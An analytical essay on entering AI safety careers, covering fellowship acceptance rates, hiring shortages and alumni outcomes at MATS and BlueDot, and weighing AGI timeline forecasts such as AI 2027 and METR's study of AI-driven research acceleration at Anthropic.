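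Safety teams at the large AI companies most wanted Iterators, because they had a long list of experiments to run. Amplifiers came next. Organisations with fewer than 10 staff also put Iterators first, followed by machine learning engineers. Those with 10 to 30 staff put Amplifiers first, because they needed help managing a growing team. Funders of independent researchers preferred Iterators to Connectors, because they would rather pay for work on a few promising directions than on many speculative new ones.

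Few organisations wanted to hire a Connector. Most small organisations already had a founder whose ideas everyone else was testing. Yet many MATS applicants hoped to become Connectors. One interviewee complained of "idea guys" who "don't actually have very good ideas".

Training times differed too. According to yams and colleagues, an Iterator from outside the field might need six months or more of study, although even an inexperienced one could help a team with many experiments to run. Organisations often hired Amplifiers who knew little about AI safety, because these hires had learned to manage people elsewhere. Connectors took longest to train, because they improved mainly by debating with experts who had little time.

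Most people needed years to develop the skills to contribute meaningfully. MATS's research phase lasted only ten weeks, so it looked for applicants who were already "90 percent of the way there". Such a fellowship can start someone's career in AI safety within months, but only because its fellows have already done most of their training.

### The shortage of supervisors

In the last quarter of 2025, John Teichman interviewed 23 hiring managers, research leads and funders for a second MATS study. They worked at AI companies, nonprofits, for-profit safety companies, think tanks, funding organisations and government bodies. MATS chose the organisations and describes the results as impressions from interviews, not statistics. Most interviews concerned technical work, so the findings on governance are less reliable.

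Technical organisations had many talented junior applicants but too few senior researchers to supervise them. A senior researcher can take on only a few people before the quality of the mentoring falls, so more money won't help a team much until it finds another senior researcher. Some larger organisations had capacity to grow, but internal limits on staff numbers stopped them.

Organisations became extremely selective and mainly hired people who could work on their own straight away. They relied most on references from trusted colleagues who had worked directly with the candidate. University references counted for little because, as one interviewee put it, "every professor says their students are brilliant". Fellowships help because a mentor can watch someone work for months, but some employers thought three months was too short to tell whether a researcher could work well without close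 supervision.

Employers also expected AI to reduce demand for junior technical staff within two to five years (roughly between late 2027 and late 2030). They found that senior engineers got more out of AI tools because they could recognise and correct badly designed code. Junior engineers often accepted the code uncritically, and someone then had to rewrite it. The interviews took place before AI agents improved substantially in 2026, so the change may come sooner.

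That forecast gives students who can already do routine experiments a reason to look for a job now, and those who can't yet do them a reason to learn something else. Most of the technical organisations expected Connectors to become more valuable within two years, as AI took over more of the experiments. This would reverse the ranking of 2024, when employers made no consistent predictions about their future needs. When a reader asked how well the 2024 study had held up, MATS replied that it had not formally checked, but that the three types still seemed useful and the emphasis was shifting.

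In governance, employers most lacked people with both policy knowledge and direct experience of government. Many technically strong candidates didn't know which agencies existed or how Congress differed from the executive branch. MATS thought people could learn much of this only on the job, and recommended placing fellows in congressional offices, agencies and think tanks. This is compatible with Wildeford's optimism about newcomers to policy, because someone can master the literature on chip export controls without knowing whom to call when a bill changes.

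### How much experience is enough

80,000 Hours' *Survey results* (2025) is more encouraging for newcomers. It contains answers from 38 people who run leading organisations working on AI risk. Several said that a BlueDot course or a fellowship could teach a talented person, or one with one to three years of relevant experience, enough about AI safety to get hired for jobs other than technical research. For policy jobs, one to three years of general policy experience seemed to be plenty.

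80,000 Hours doesn't report how many people it asked or how many it meant by "several", and it wrote the summary to encourage job hunters. The answers also describe two different periods. A lawyer or project manager with three years' experience could take a five-day course and apply for jobs the next week, but a new graduate might need three years of work first. The respondents had most trouble finding chiefs of staff, people with policy experience, Mandarin speakers, and European citizens who knew about AI. Few people could gain any of these qualifications in three months.

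BlueDot Impact's *We asked AI safety orgs about their hiring needs* reports a similar view from more than 10 hiring managers, who wanted people who could lead work independently and "hit the ground running". A few impressive projects could show this as well as years of employment, which leaves some room for beginners who learn unusually fast.

Job advertisements are less encouraging for newcomers. *AIS Hiring Snapshot* (2026) counted 69 open jobs at eight AI safety organisations on 17 June. Only about four (6%) were open to people early in their careers, meaning the title included a word such as "intern" or "fellow", or the employer asked for no more than two years' experience. Another 46% had explicitly senior titles. The count left out the leading AI companies and any organisation whose vacancies a program couldn't read. It may also exaggerate the shortage of early-career jobs, because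 senior jobs probably take longer to fill and so are more likely to be open on any given day.

### Who gets into the fellowships

With so few junior jobs, many newcomers apply for fellowships first. MATS's *How many applicants made it to each stage?* reports that 2,203 people applied for summer 2026 and 126 (5.7%) received offers. A language model screened and scored the applications, 804 people then applied to particular mentors, and mentors shortlisted 189.

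Policy was no easier to enter than technical research. MATS made offers to 17 of the 445 people who chose the policy and strategy track (3.8%) and to 107 of the 1,683 who chose experimental research (6.4%). People could choose several tracks, so the groups overlap.

Competition for places has increased a great deal. According to a comment on *AI safety undervalues founders*, MATS accepted 33% of applicants in summer 2022, its first programme with open applications. Pivotal, another research fellowship, usually accepts about 3% and says similar programmes accept 1–5%. If programmes' decisions were independent, someone with a 5% chance at each of five would have about a 23% chance of at least one offer. The actual chance would be lower, because a weakness that leads one programme to reject an applicant will often lead others to do the same.

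Reapplying may help. MATS's *Do returning applicants do better than first-timers?* found that mentors shortlisted 15.2% of the 567 returning applicants, compared with 6.2% of first-time applicants. Some returning applicants had probably improved, but the gap may also exist partly because weaker candidates gave up after one rejection. Anyone who has to wait for another round will probably take longer than three months.

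Rejection doesn't reliably show that a person would have done badly. An overview by MATS (2026) compared applications with the ratings that mentors later gave fellows. Information from the applications explained 8% to 34% of the variation in ratings, depending on the cohort. Scores on a timed programming test predicted who got in but not how mentors rated them. These predictions are weak partly because only successful applicants receive ratings, and they are all fairly strong. Still, applicants just below the cut-off are probably not much worse than those just above it.

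There are no comparable figures for the number of applicants per job. In *Do AI safety talent programmes work* (2026), Laura Thomas-Walters suggested collecting them, along with data on how long vacancies stay open, and asked employers to share what they had.

### What happens to graduates

MATS and BlueDot Impact report that many of their graduates later work in AI safety. The most detailed figures come from surveys of MATS alumni in 2024 and 2025 and from BlueDot's *2022 AI alignment course impact*.

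| Group | Reported outcome | People behind the figure | Survey response rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATS alumni, 2024 | 49% in AI safety jobs or internships, 29% researching independently | 72 respondents from the first four programmes | 46% |
| MATS alumni, 2025 | 83–100% of each cohort at an AI safety organisation | 106 respondents, in groups of 4 to 20 | Not given |
| MATS alumni from before 2025 | 80% working on AI safety or security | Not given | Not given |
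| BlueDot Impact's 2022 course, followed until 2024 | 36% working about full-time on AI safety | 342 people offered places | Not given |
| BlueDot Impact graduates, current claim | 25% in "impactful roles" within six months | Not given | Not given |

None of these figures has a comparison group, so none shows how many people would have entered the field anyway.

Of about 157 alumni, 72 answered the 2024 survey, and about 56 of those were working on AI safety. The true share among all alumni could be anywhere from 36%, if none of the non-respondents were working on it, to 90%, if all of them were. Respondents had finished their fellowships between a few months and about two years earlier, so the survey can't show how quickly they found work. Those researching independently may not have had an employer.

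The 2025 figures deserve less weight. MATS warns that successful alumni were more likely to answer the survey and treats the results as an upper limit. The table also places all 18 respondents from one cohort at leading AI companies, which is hard to believe, and its 83–100% for AI safety organisations differs from the 50–80% or more in the written summary. The answers on publications are more plausible. In the two newest cohorts, 40% and 33% had published since MATS, compared with 64–100% in older ones. Research evidently takes a while to publish, even for people who passed a very selective admissions process.

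BlueDot Impact's study of its 2022 course comes closest to measuring whether training helps people enter the field. When the course began, 18 of its 342 students were already working on AI safety, and two years later 123 were. Of the 105 newcomers, 85 had already wanted to enter the field. The other 20 had not expressed interest in doing so, and BlueDot believes most of them would not be working in it without the course. The course cost about £440 per student, or roughly £7,500 for each of those 20. Even if BlueDot were wrong about half of them, the cost would be about £15,000 each, which is still cheap. But BlueDot accepted 342 of 450 applicants for that course, and far fewer people were competing for jobs then.

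BlueDot's newer claim, that 25% of graduates are in "impactful roles" within six months, is more relevant to how quickly newcomers can find jobs. But without a definition of "impactful roles", readers can't tell whether these jobs are in AI safety or whether some graduates already had them.

Thomas-Walters found that of 17 programmes that train people for AI safety, none had published a comparison of its participants with rejected applicants or any other group, and only two gave a response rate for the survey behind their claims. Thomas-Walters proposed comparing people who narrowly got in with people who narrowly missed out, since programmes already have applicants' scores and could look up their later jobs online.

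Kidd replied that MATS's main aim was to get talented people into AI safety careers sooner, not only to place people who would otherwise never have found a job there. When another commenter suggested choosing some fellows at random, Kidd objected that AGI might be only a few years away, that "every MATS cohort counts", and that mentors would not accept fellows they hadn't chosen. These are fair objections to a randomised trial, but they don't apply to a study of past applicants. Short timelines also make it more important to know whether a programme works before sending thousands more people towards it.

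A near-miss comparison, which studies people near the cut-off, would mostly leave out the strongest participants. Someone who works with the ML4Good bootcamps expected the best three of 15 participants to achieve more than the other 12 combined. Thomas-Walters answered that the strongest participants are also the most likely to succeed without help.

### Moving into the field in three months

Beard's three-month estimate comes from an adviser's experience, and advisers are more likely to hear from clients who have found jobs than from those who have stopped looking.

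Newcomers can find work quickly, as the software engineer who entered AI policy in three months did. In summer 2023 the engineer expected to need a few years to build skills and contacts. Instead, a job came up organising a high-level international policy event, so that an AI policy expert could concentrate on the guests and discussions. The job was mostly operations work, and knowing about AI safety helped mainly with planning the programme and deciding whom to invite.

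The engineer had seen the advertisement but ignored it because it was for an internship and asked for event-planning experience. The head of an AI safety centre where the engineer had volunteered then personally suggested it. The event went well, but the work was extremely hard, and the engineer later wished they had insisted on a fixed amount of weekly mentoring before taking the job. Someone who did everything else the same but lacked that contact, or the savings to volunteer and wait, could still have been looking for work a year later.

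Other accounts vary just as much. *My MATS 11.0 application experience* describes how its writer got a place with OpenAI's safety team despite having no machine learning experience on their CV. *2026 Winter AI Safety Fellowship Application Experiences Results* (2025) describes a MATS application that took 22 hours, including a three-hour work test, and ended without an offer. Getting a fellowship doesn't guarantee a job, either. One respondent to the 2024 MATS alumni survey had been applying for AI safety jobs "for years" and had begun to doubt that they could make a difference.

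These are single cases, and successful people have more reason to write about their experience. A larger group, 2,077 people, applied to MATS for summer 2026 and got no offer. Some will have joined other programmes or found jobs directly, but nobody has published what became of them.

### More work or more competition

If the number of jobs is fixed, an extra applicant helps only if they are better than the person who would otherwise have been hired. Suppose the best candidate for a job would do 10 units of good and the runner-up 9. Persuading the best candidate to apply adds 1 unit, or more if the runner-up then finds other useful work.

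The field is growing more slowly than the number of people trying to join it. According to *AI safety undervalues founders*, applications for MATS fellowships have been growing 80% a year, while the number of researchers has been growing 25%. At those rates, the number of applications per researcher doubles in about two years.

Thomas-Walters cites an estimate by Weronika Żurek that 2,000 to 2,500 people will complete AI safety research fellowships in 2026. Erwan estimates that 2,000 to 3,000 people work full-time on making AI go well. If that total grew by 25% in a year, there would be 500 to 750 new jobs, or one for every three to five fellows. The comparison is rough, because some people take more than one fellowship, others return to a doctorate, and existing staff leave jobs that newcomers can fill. But the gap is large enough that many fellows will probably not find a full-time job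 in the field soon after they finish.

More applicants could still raise output by letting programmes choose better people, but there is little sign of this at MATS. MATS's *How has the applicant pool changed across cohorts?* reports that applications rose from 878 for its seventh programme to 1,454 for its eighth. Mentors' average ratings of fellows, however, stayed between 7.2 and 7.5 out of 10 from the sixth programme to the ninth. Mentors may have raised their standards as fellows improved, which would hide a real gain. It is also possible that such a noisy selection process gains little from a larger pool of applicants.

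Applying takes time. The unsuccessful MATS applicant spent four hours on the general form alone. If all 2,077 people who got no offer for summer 2026 did the same, they spent more than 8,000 hours in total, or over four years of full-time work. Applicants can reuse some of their answers elsewhere. *How to properly reject AI safety fellowship applicants* suggests that organisations share the work of assessing people for similar jobs, as employers in some other industries do.

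Advice to enter the field quickly will help more if it reaches people who can relieve the shortages. An experienced research manager who joins a team may make room for several juniors, and a former congressional aide can do work that a new graduate can't. Founders can create jobs, though a new organisation also needs senior staff. The supply of mentors may be improving. Applications to mentor at MATS have been growing 2.2-fold a year, faster than applications to be a fellow, although Kidd says strong mentors are still much rarer than strong fellows.

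A student with none of this experience has a harder choice. One reader of the 2026 MATS study asked where junior people could build career capital if AI safety organisations had no room to train them. Some employers in the 80,000 Hours survey recommended start-ups, where a beginner can learn engineering or operations from people who have time to teach. That could take a year or more, but it doesn't take a place from another newcomer to AI safety.

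## Whether the forecasts justified reorganising career advice

Advisers who tell people to hurry need forecasts that can distinguish AGI in three years from AGI in fifteen. Since 80,000 Hours changed its strategy in March 2025, critics have argued that its evidence was too weak to make that distinction.

### Plausible, likely, or worth acting on

There are three different claims about AGI by 2030: that it is plausible, that it is likely, and that career advice should change even if it is only plausible. A 15% chance would be enough for the first claim, but the second requires a chance above 50%. Whether advice should change also depends on what people stand to lose, just as a family can sensibly insure a house without expecting it to burn down.

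80,000 Hours claimed that AGI by 2030 was plausible and that its own work should change as a result. It did not claim that this was likely. In 80,000 Hours' case for prioritising AI risks, Todd similarly wrote that there was "a real chance" of AI causing explosive economic and technological change within five years. Evidence that AGI probably won't arrive by 2030 would therefore not refute either claim.

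"Plausible" is still too vague to guide an individual. In the earlier example, a quick route into the field was better than a six-year doctorate if the chance of early AGI was above 60%, or above about 43% if early work did twice as much good. A reader who took "plausible" to mean 15% should choose the doctorate in both cases, while one who took it to mean 50% should choose the quick route if early work did twice as much good. 80,000 Hours had better grounds for changing its own priorities, because its case for doing so did not rest only on when AGI would arrive.

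### The trouble with the Metaculus question

80,000 Hours cited the Metaculus forecast for AGI in its announcement. One reader admired the organisation for making a socially awkward decision but strongly objected to this evidence. The forecast question's conditions did not test whether AI could complete long projects or learn new work as quickly as people do, and the reader thought AI was still relatively bad at both. An AI that met those conditions might soon be able to replace most office workers, but that was a large assumption.

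80,000 Hours agreed that the question was "a mediocre proxy for AGI". It had included the forecast mainly to show how far expectations had moved, and knew of no closer question on a public prediction market. One footnote in its internal strategy document had explained the mismatch, and another defined AGI as AI that performs as well as at least half of skilled adults at a wide range of non-physical tasks, including learning new skills. 80,000 Hours cut both footnotes from the forum version to save space, so forum readers saw a date without the definition staff were using.

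The Metaculus median moved to a later date during 2025, but 80,000 Hours kept its strategy. This suggests the forecast mattered less to the decision than the announcement implied.

### titotal's critique of *AI 2027*

titotal (2025), in *A deep critique of AI 2027’s bad timeline models*, examined the forecast that accompanied the *AI 2027* scenario. titotal is a computational physicist who claims no special expertise in AI. The forecast was for "superhuman coders", which titotal describes as AI able to do an AI researcher's job 30 times as fast and as cheaply as a person.

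One of the forecasters' methods used METR's measurements of the length of tasks AI can complete, based on how long they take a person. In early 2025, AI succeeded 80% of the time on tasks that took people about 15 minutes. The forecasters gave roughly a 40% chance that this length would keep doubling at a steady rate, and roughly another 40% that the first doubling would take 4.5 months and each later one would take 10% less time than the one before.

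On that curve, an endless series of doublings takes a limited time:

4.5 + 4.05 + 3.645 + … = 4.5 ÷ 0.1 = 45 months.

The task length therefore becomes infinite in under four years, whatever its starting value. titotal pointed out that an AI limited to tasks lasting a nanosecond would still become a superhuman coder before the end of 2029. The forecasters switched to another method after a certain point, so they could reply that the curve needed to hold only for a while. They would still need evidence for choosing this curve over others, and titotal found very little. One of the forecasters' arguments supported slower growth, and Eli Lifland, a co-author, agreed to remove it.

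titotal then drew six curves that could arguably fit the same data. They gave dates for superhuman coders ranging from mid-2026 to never. The fastest has turned out to be wrong, since the forecasters were still waiting for a somewhat easier milestone in August 2026. The slowest, which levelled off at tasks of about 10 hours, also looks wrong now that AI has completed software projects that would take a person months.

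Lifland and Daniel Kokotajlo paid titotal $500 for finding mistakes in their forecast, but still considered superhuman coders by 2027 a serious possibility. They thought the forecast was "unfortunately" the best available and challenged others to produce a better one.

titotal objected most to people "basing life decisions" on such models, which titotal had seen happen, and recommended plans that would hold up under extreme uncertainty. Another reader wondered which better models people were supposed to use instead. A student who ignores every model and begins a six-year doctorate is also betting on a date. titotal's warning applies most clearly to plans that need AGI to arrive in a particular year, such as leaving university because a scenario is set in 2027.

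80,000 Hours can't have based its March 2025 announcement on *AI 2027*, which came out two weeks later, but its film about the scenario helped to spread it. Many viewers will remember the year in the title, although it was none of the authors' median forecast at publication. On AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland said that the story's dates were similar to Kokotajlo's median when they began writing. He also said that vague scenarios are more likely to come true, but that working out a specific scenario in detail is useful even if that scenario is unlikely.

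### Forecasts that moved later and then earlier

AI progressed quickly during 2025, but not as quickly as some people had thought possible. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reports having seen reasonable arguments that AI might complete half of the eight-hour tasks on METR's tests by August, but it had not done so. The length of task that AI could complete was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical rate of about every 210 days, but without any very large jumps.

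Lifland's forecast moved later at first, then earlier. When *AI 2027* came out, his median for superhuman coders was 2030. Before spring 2026, he didn't expect even an automated coder, an easier milestone, until early 2032. In April 2026, the *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* moved that date to mid-2030 and Kokotajlo's from late 2029 to mid-2028. Lifland and Kokotajlo cited faster progress on METR's tests and the growing use of coding agents.

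In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) also compared real events with their scenario, and estimated that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the predicted pace. They later raised this estimate to about 75%. One critic objected that much of the 65% came from benchmark scores and data centre construction. By Lifland and Kokotajlo's own figures, AI's speed-up of research was only 17% of what they had predicted for that point.

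In August 2026, the AI Futures Project made three predictions of when an automated coder would arrive, extrapolating from the length of tasks AI could complete, from the speed-up AI gave programmers, and from AI companies' revenue. The dates were similar, which made the forecasters somewhat more confident. But the same people had chosen the inputs for all three predictions, and they acknowledged they might have been subconsciously biased towards their existing views.

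Three months later, Lifland and colleagues concluded from new evidence that AI was already speeding up progress by a factor of 1.7. They said that even the most aggressive version of their August model had given this less than a 4% chance of happening by November. The model had badly underestimated the speed-up, whereas titotal had feared the opposite error.

The 2026 forecasts are hard to compare because people were predicting different things.

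| Forecaster | Event | Forecast |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasters Todd met in February | Automated AI R&D | 10% chance in 2026 |
| Jack Clark of Anthropic, spring | Automated AI R&D | 60% by the end of 2028 |
| Toby Ord, July | Transformative AI | 50% by 2038 |
| Brendan Halstead of the AI Futures Project, August | Automated coder | 60% by January 2030 |
| *AI 2027* authors, November | AI that makes human researchers unnecessary to a company | Likely in 2027, without a substantial deliberate slowdown |

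If 2026 ends without automated AI R&D, that will be little evidence against the people who gave it a 10% chance, because they thought that outcome 90% likely. Clark's forecast will be a better test, but not until the end of 2028. Todd told 80,000 Hours that many people at Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI had come to views like Clark's after seeing AI do more of their work and projecting that trend a few years ahead. These employees see unreleased models before anyone else, but they also have reasons to believe in their employers' products.

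### What METR found at Anthropic

The new evidence came from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). A small METR team spent 11 weeks studying internal performance data, computing power, staffing and employee surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026). The team estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before. It was confident that faster growth in computing power did not explain this, and tentatively attributed about 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

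The estimate of the speed-up ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on the method used to analyse the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 times when other companies' models are included. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help competitors. METR could share its main conclusions, but outsiders can't check much of the reasoning behind them.

In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Ajeya Cotra (2026) argues that doubling the pace of AI progress is a bigger change than it seems. Cotra works at METR but did not take part in the study or see the full evidence. AI improves through more computing power and better methods. If each had supplied half of past progress, doubling the pace through methods alone would require them to improve three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power to test their ideas, so in a simple model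 where labour and experiments matter equally, tripling the pace of improvement in methods would take nine times as much labour. Cotra settles on a range of 4 to 9 times as much labour, then raises it to perhaps 10 because good ideas get harder to find.

Anthropic staff informally report a speed-up of about 12 times, which roughly agrees with this result, though people may overestimate how much AI helps them. The result also depends heavily on METR's uncertain starting figure. Under the same assumptions, an overall speed-up of 1.4 times would require methods to improve 1.8 times as fast and would need only about 3.2 times as much labour.

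According to Cotra, the simplest extrapolation puts superintelligence within a year if the acceleration remains self-reinforcing. Lifland and colleagues tried several simple extrapolations and got dates from mid-2027 to mid-2028 for AI that could replace a company's human researchers. They published within days of METR's report because they thought the matter urgent, and warned that their modelling might contain errors. Their conclusions and Cotra's do not independently confirm each other, because both depend mainly on METR's study of a single company.

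Even so, the study should make people take early dates more seriously. Suppose someone thought there was a 25% chance that AI R&D would be automated by the end of 2028, and thinks a result like METR's is three times as likely if that happens as if it doesn't. They should now raise their estimate to 50%, which is a large increase but still leaves a later date equally likely.

### Why fast progress does not settle the date

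*Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (Wiblin, 2026) lists 14 mistakes that Ord thinks people often make. One is to extend a trend without knowing what level it must reach for AGI. Even if the length of tasks AI can complete keeps growing at the predicted rate, nobody knows what length corresponds to AGI. After AI masters one benchmark, it may still need one more ability, or ten. Another mistake is to assume that companies can keep increasing computing power at the same rate, although some of the recent growth came from diverting existing chip production to AI.

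Ord also distinguishes forecasts of what could happen from forecasts of what will happen. The AI Futures Project decided in August to forecast how soon AI could reach each milestone if development went as fast as technically possible. Someone choosing a career has to consider whether governments or companies will slow development, so the dates they plan around should usually be somewhat later than those forecasts.

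Ord's main technical doubt is about work that nobody can check quickly. AI improved rapidly at mathematics and programming partly because it could attempt a problem many times and learn which answers were right. To learn to run a café the same way, it might first have to run 100,000 unprofitable ones. Ord was impressed when AI disproved a famous conjecture by Paul Erdős, but thought choosing interesting questions and inventing new concepts were further steps. If AI research depends on those steps, automating the programming may not cause runaway progress.

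In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) describe a "growing chasm" between what AI can do on easily checked tasks and on open-ended ones. In their first tests of open-ended AI research, experts clearly rejected papers written by leading AI agents. METR's evidence came largely from tasks with clear answers, so both findings could be right. The disagreement is about how much of AI research is each kind of work. If Kapoor and colleagues find that AI-written papers start to pass expert review, one of the best reasons for expecting AGI later will be much weaker.

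Kapoor and colleagues expect AI to keep improving quickly, but they think its effects on society will depend on how fast people and organisations change, which will be slower. AI might discover a drug in a day, for example, but the clinical trials could still take years. Ord makes a similar point about jobs, comparing a new superintelligence to a brilliant graduate who lacks the experience to run Apple. He thinks the superintelligence could need anywhere from six months to 20 years to catch up, depending on the job.

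If they are right, someone who trains for several years could still help with medicine, employment or the reform of institutions. Kapoor and colleagues call society's resilience to AI's dangers the most neglected defence, and much of the work of building it would continue after AGI. The argument is less reassuring for someone who wants to prevent AI from escaping human control, because a dangerous system could cause harm from inside the company that built it, even if hospitals and law firms were adopting AI slowly.

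Ord recorded the interview on 2 July, four months before METR published its study. He already thought transformative AI could arrive within nine months, though he considered a later date more likely.

### The costs of hurrying and of waiting

A person who hurries and is wrong about timelines may have left a degree they can't resume or a project that was about to produce results. One campaigner for a pause in AI development has seen people abandon projects that might have done the most good in 2029, then spend months looking for faster ones, which were usually worse. A project that would do 1 unit of good in 2027, 3 in 2028 and 6 in 2029 would still do 4 units if AGI arrived at the end of 2028, but people who abandon such projects often assume that unfinished work has no value.

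Someone who waits may miss the period when help matters most if AGI comes early. If L is the loss from hurrying when AGI comes late, and M is the loss from waiting when it comes early, hurrying is better when the probability of early AGI is above L ÷ (L + M). A software engineer who could easily return to their old job might have nine times as much to lose by waiting as by hurrying, so hurrying would be better if the probability were above 10%. For a student who would lose a funded doctorate and could do little good in the next few years, L might be twice M, and the probability would have to be above 67%.

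Showing only that early AGI is plausible could therefore justify a career change for the engineer but not for the student. Todd's advice largely allowed for this by telling younger people to build skills first, but readers who saw only the headline date could easily miss the distinction.

Ord thinks people give too much weight to how foolish they would feel if AI made years of work obsolete. They might feel like a "chump" even if the work had been a good bet, and so might someone who hurries to prepare for an AGI that doesn't arrive.

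Advisers also risk their credibility. If AGI hasn't arrived by 2031, an organisation that gave it a 25% chance by 2030 will have done little damage to its forecasting record. Someone who initially thought 25% and 5% were equally likely to be the right figure should still give 25% a 44% chance of having been the better one. But the public will probably remember "AGI by 2030" and *AI 2027* better than any probability, and may distrust the next warning from the same people. Critics can judge a forecast more fairly if the adviser publishes a probability and a definition of AGI with the date.

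Waiting for stronger evidence is also risky, because it may arrive when little time is left. Someone who began changing careers when 80,000 Hours announced its strategy had about 33 months before the end of 2027, compared with about 14 for someone who waited for METR's study. If AGI doesn't come until 2038, though, the person who waited will have lost about 20 months out of roughly 13 years.
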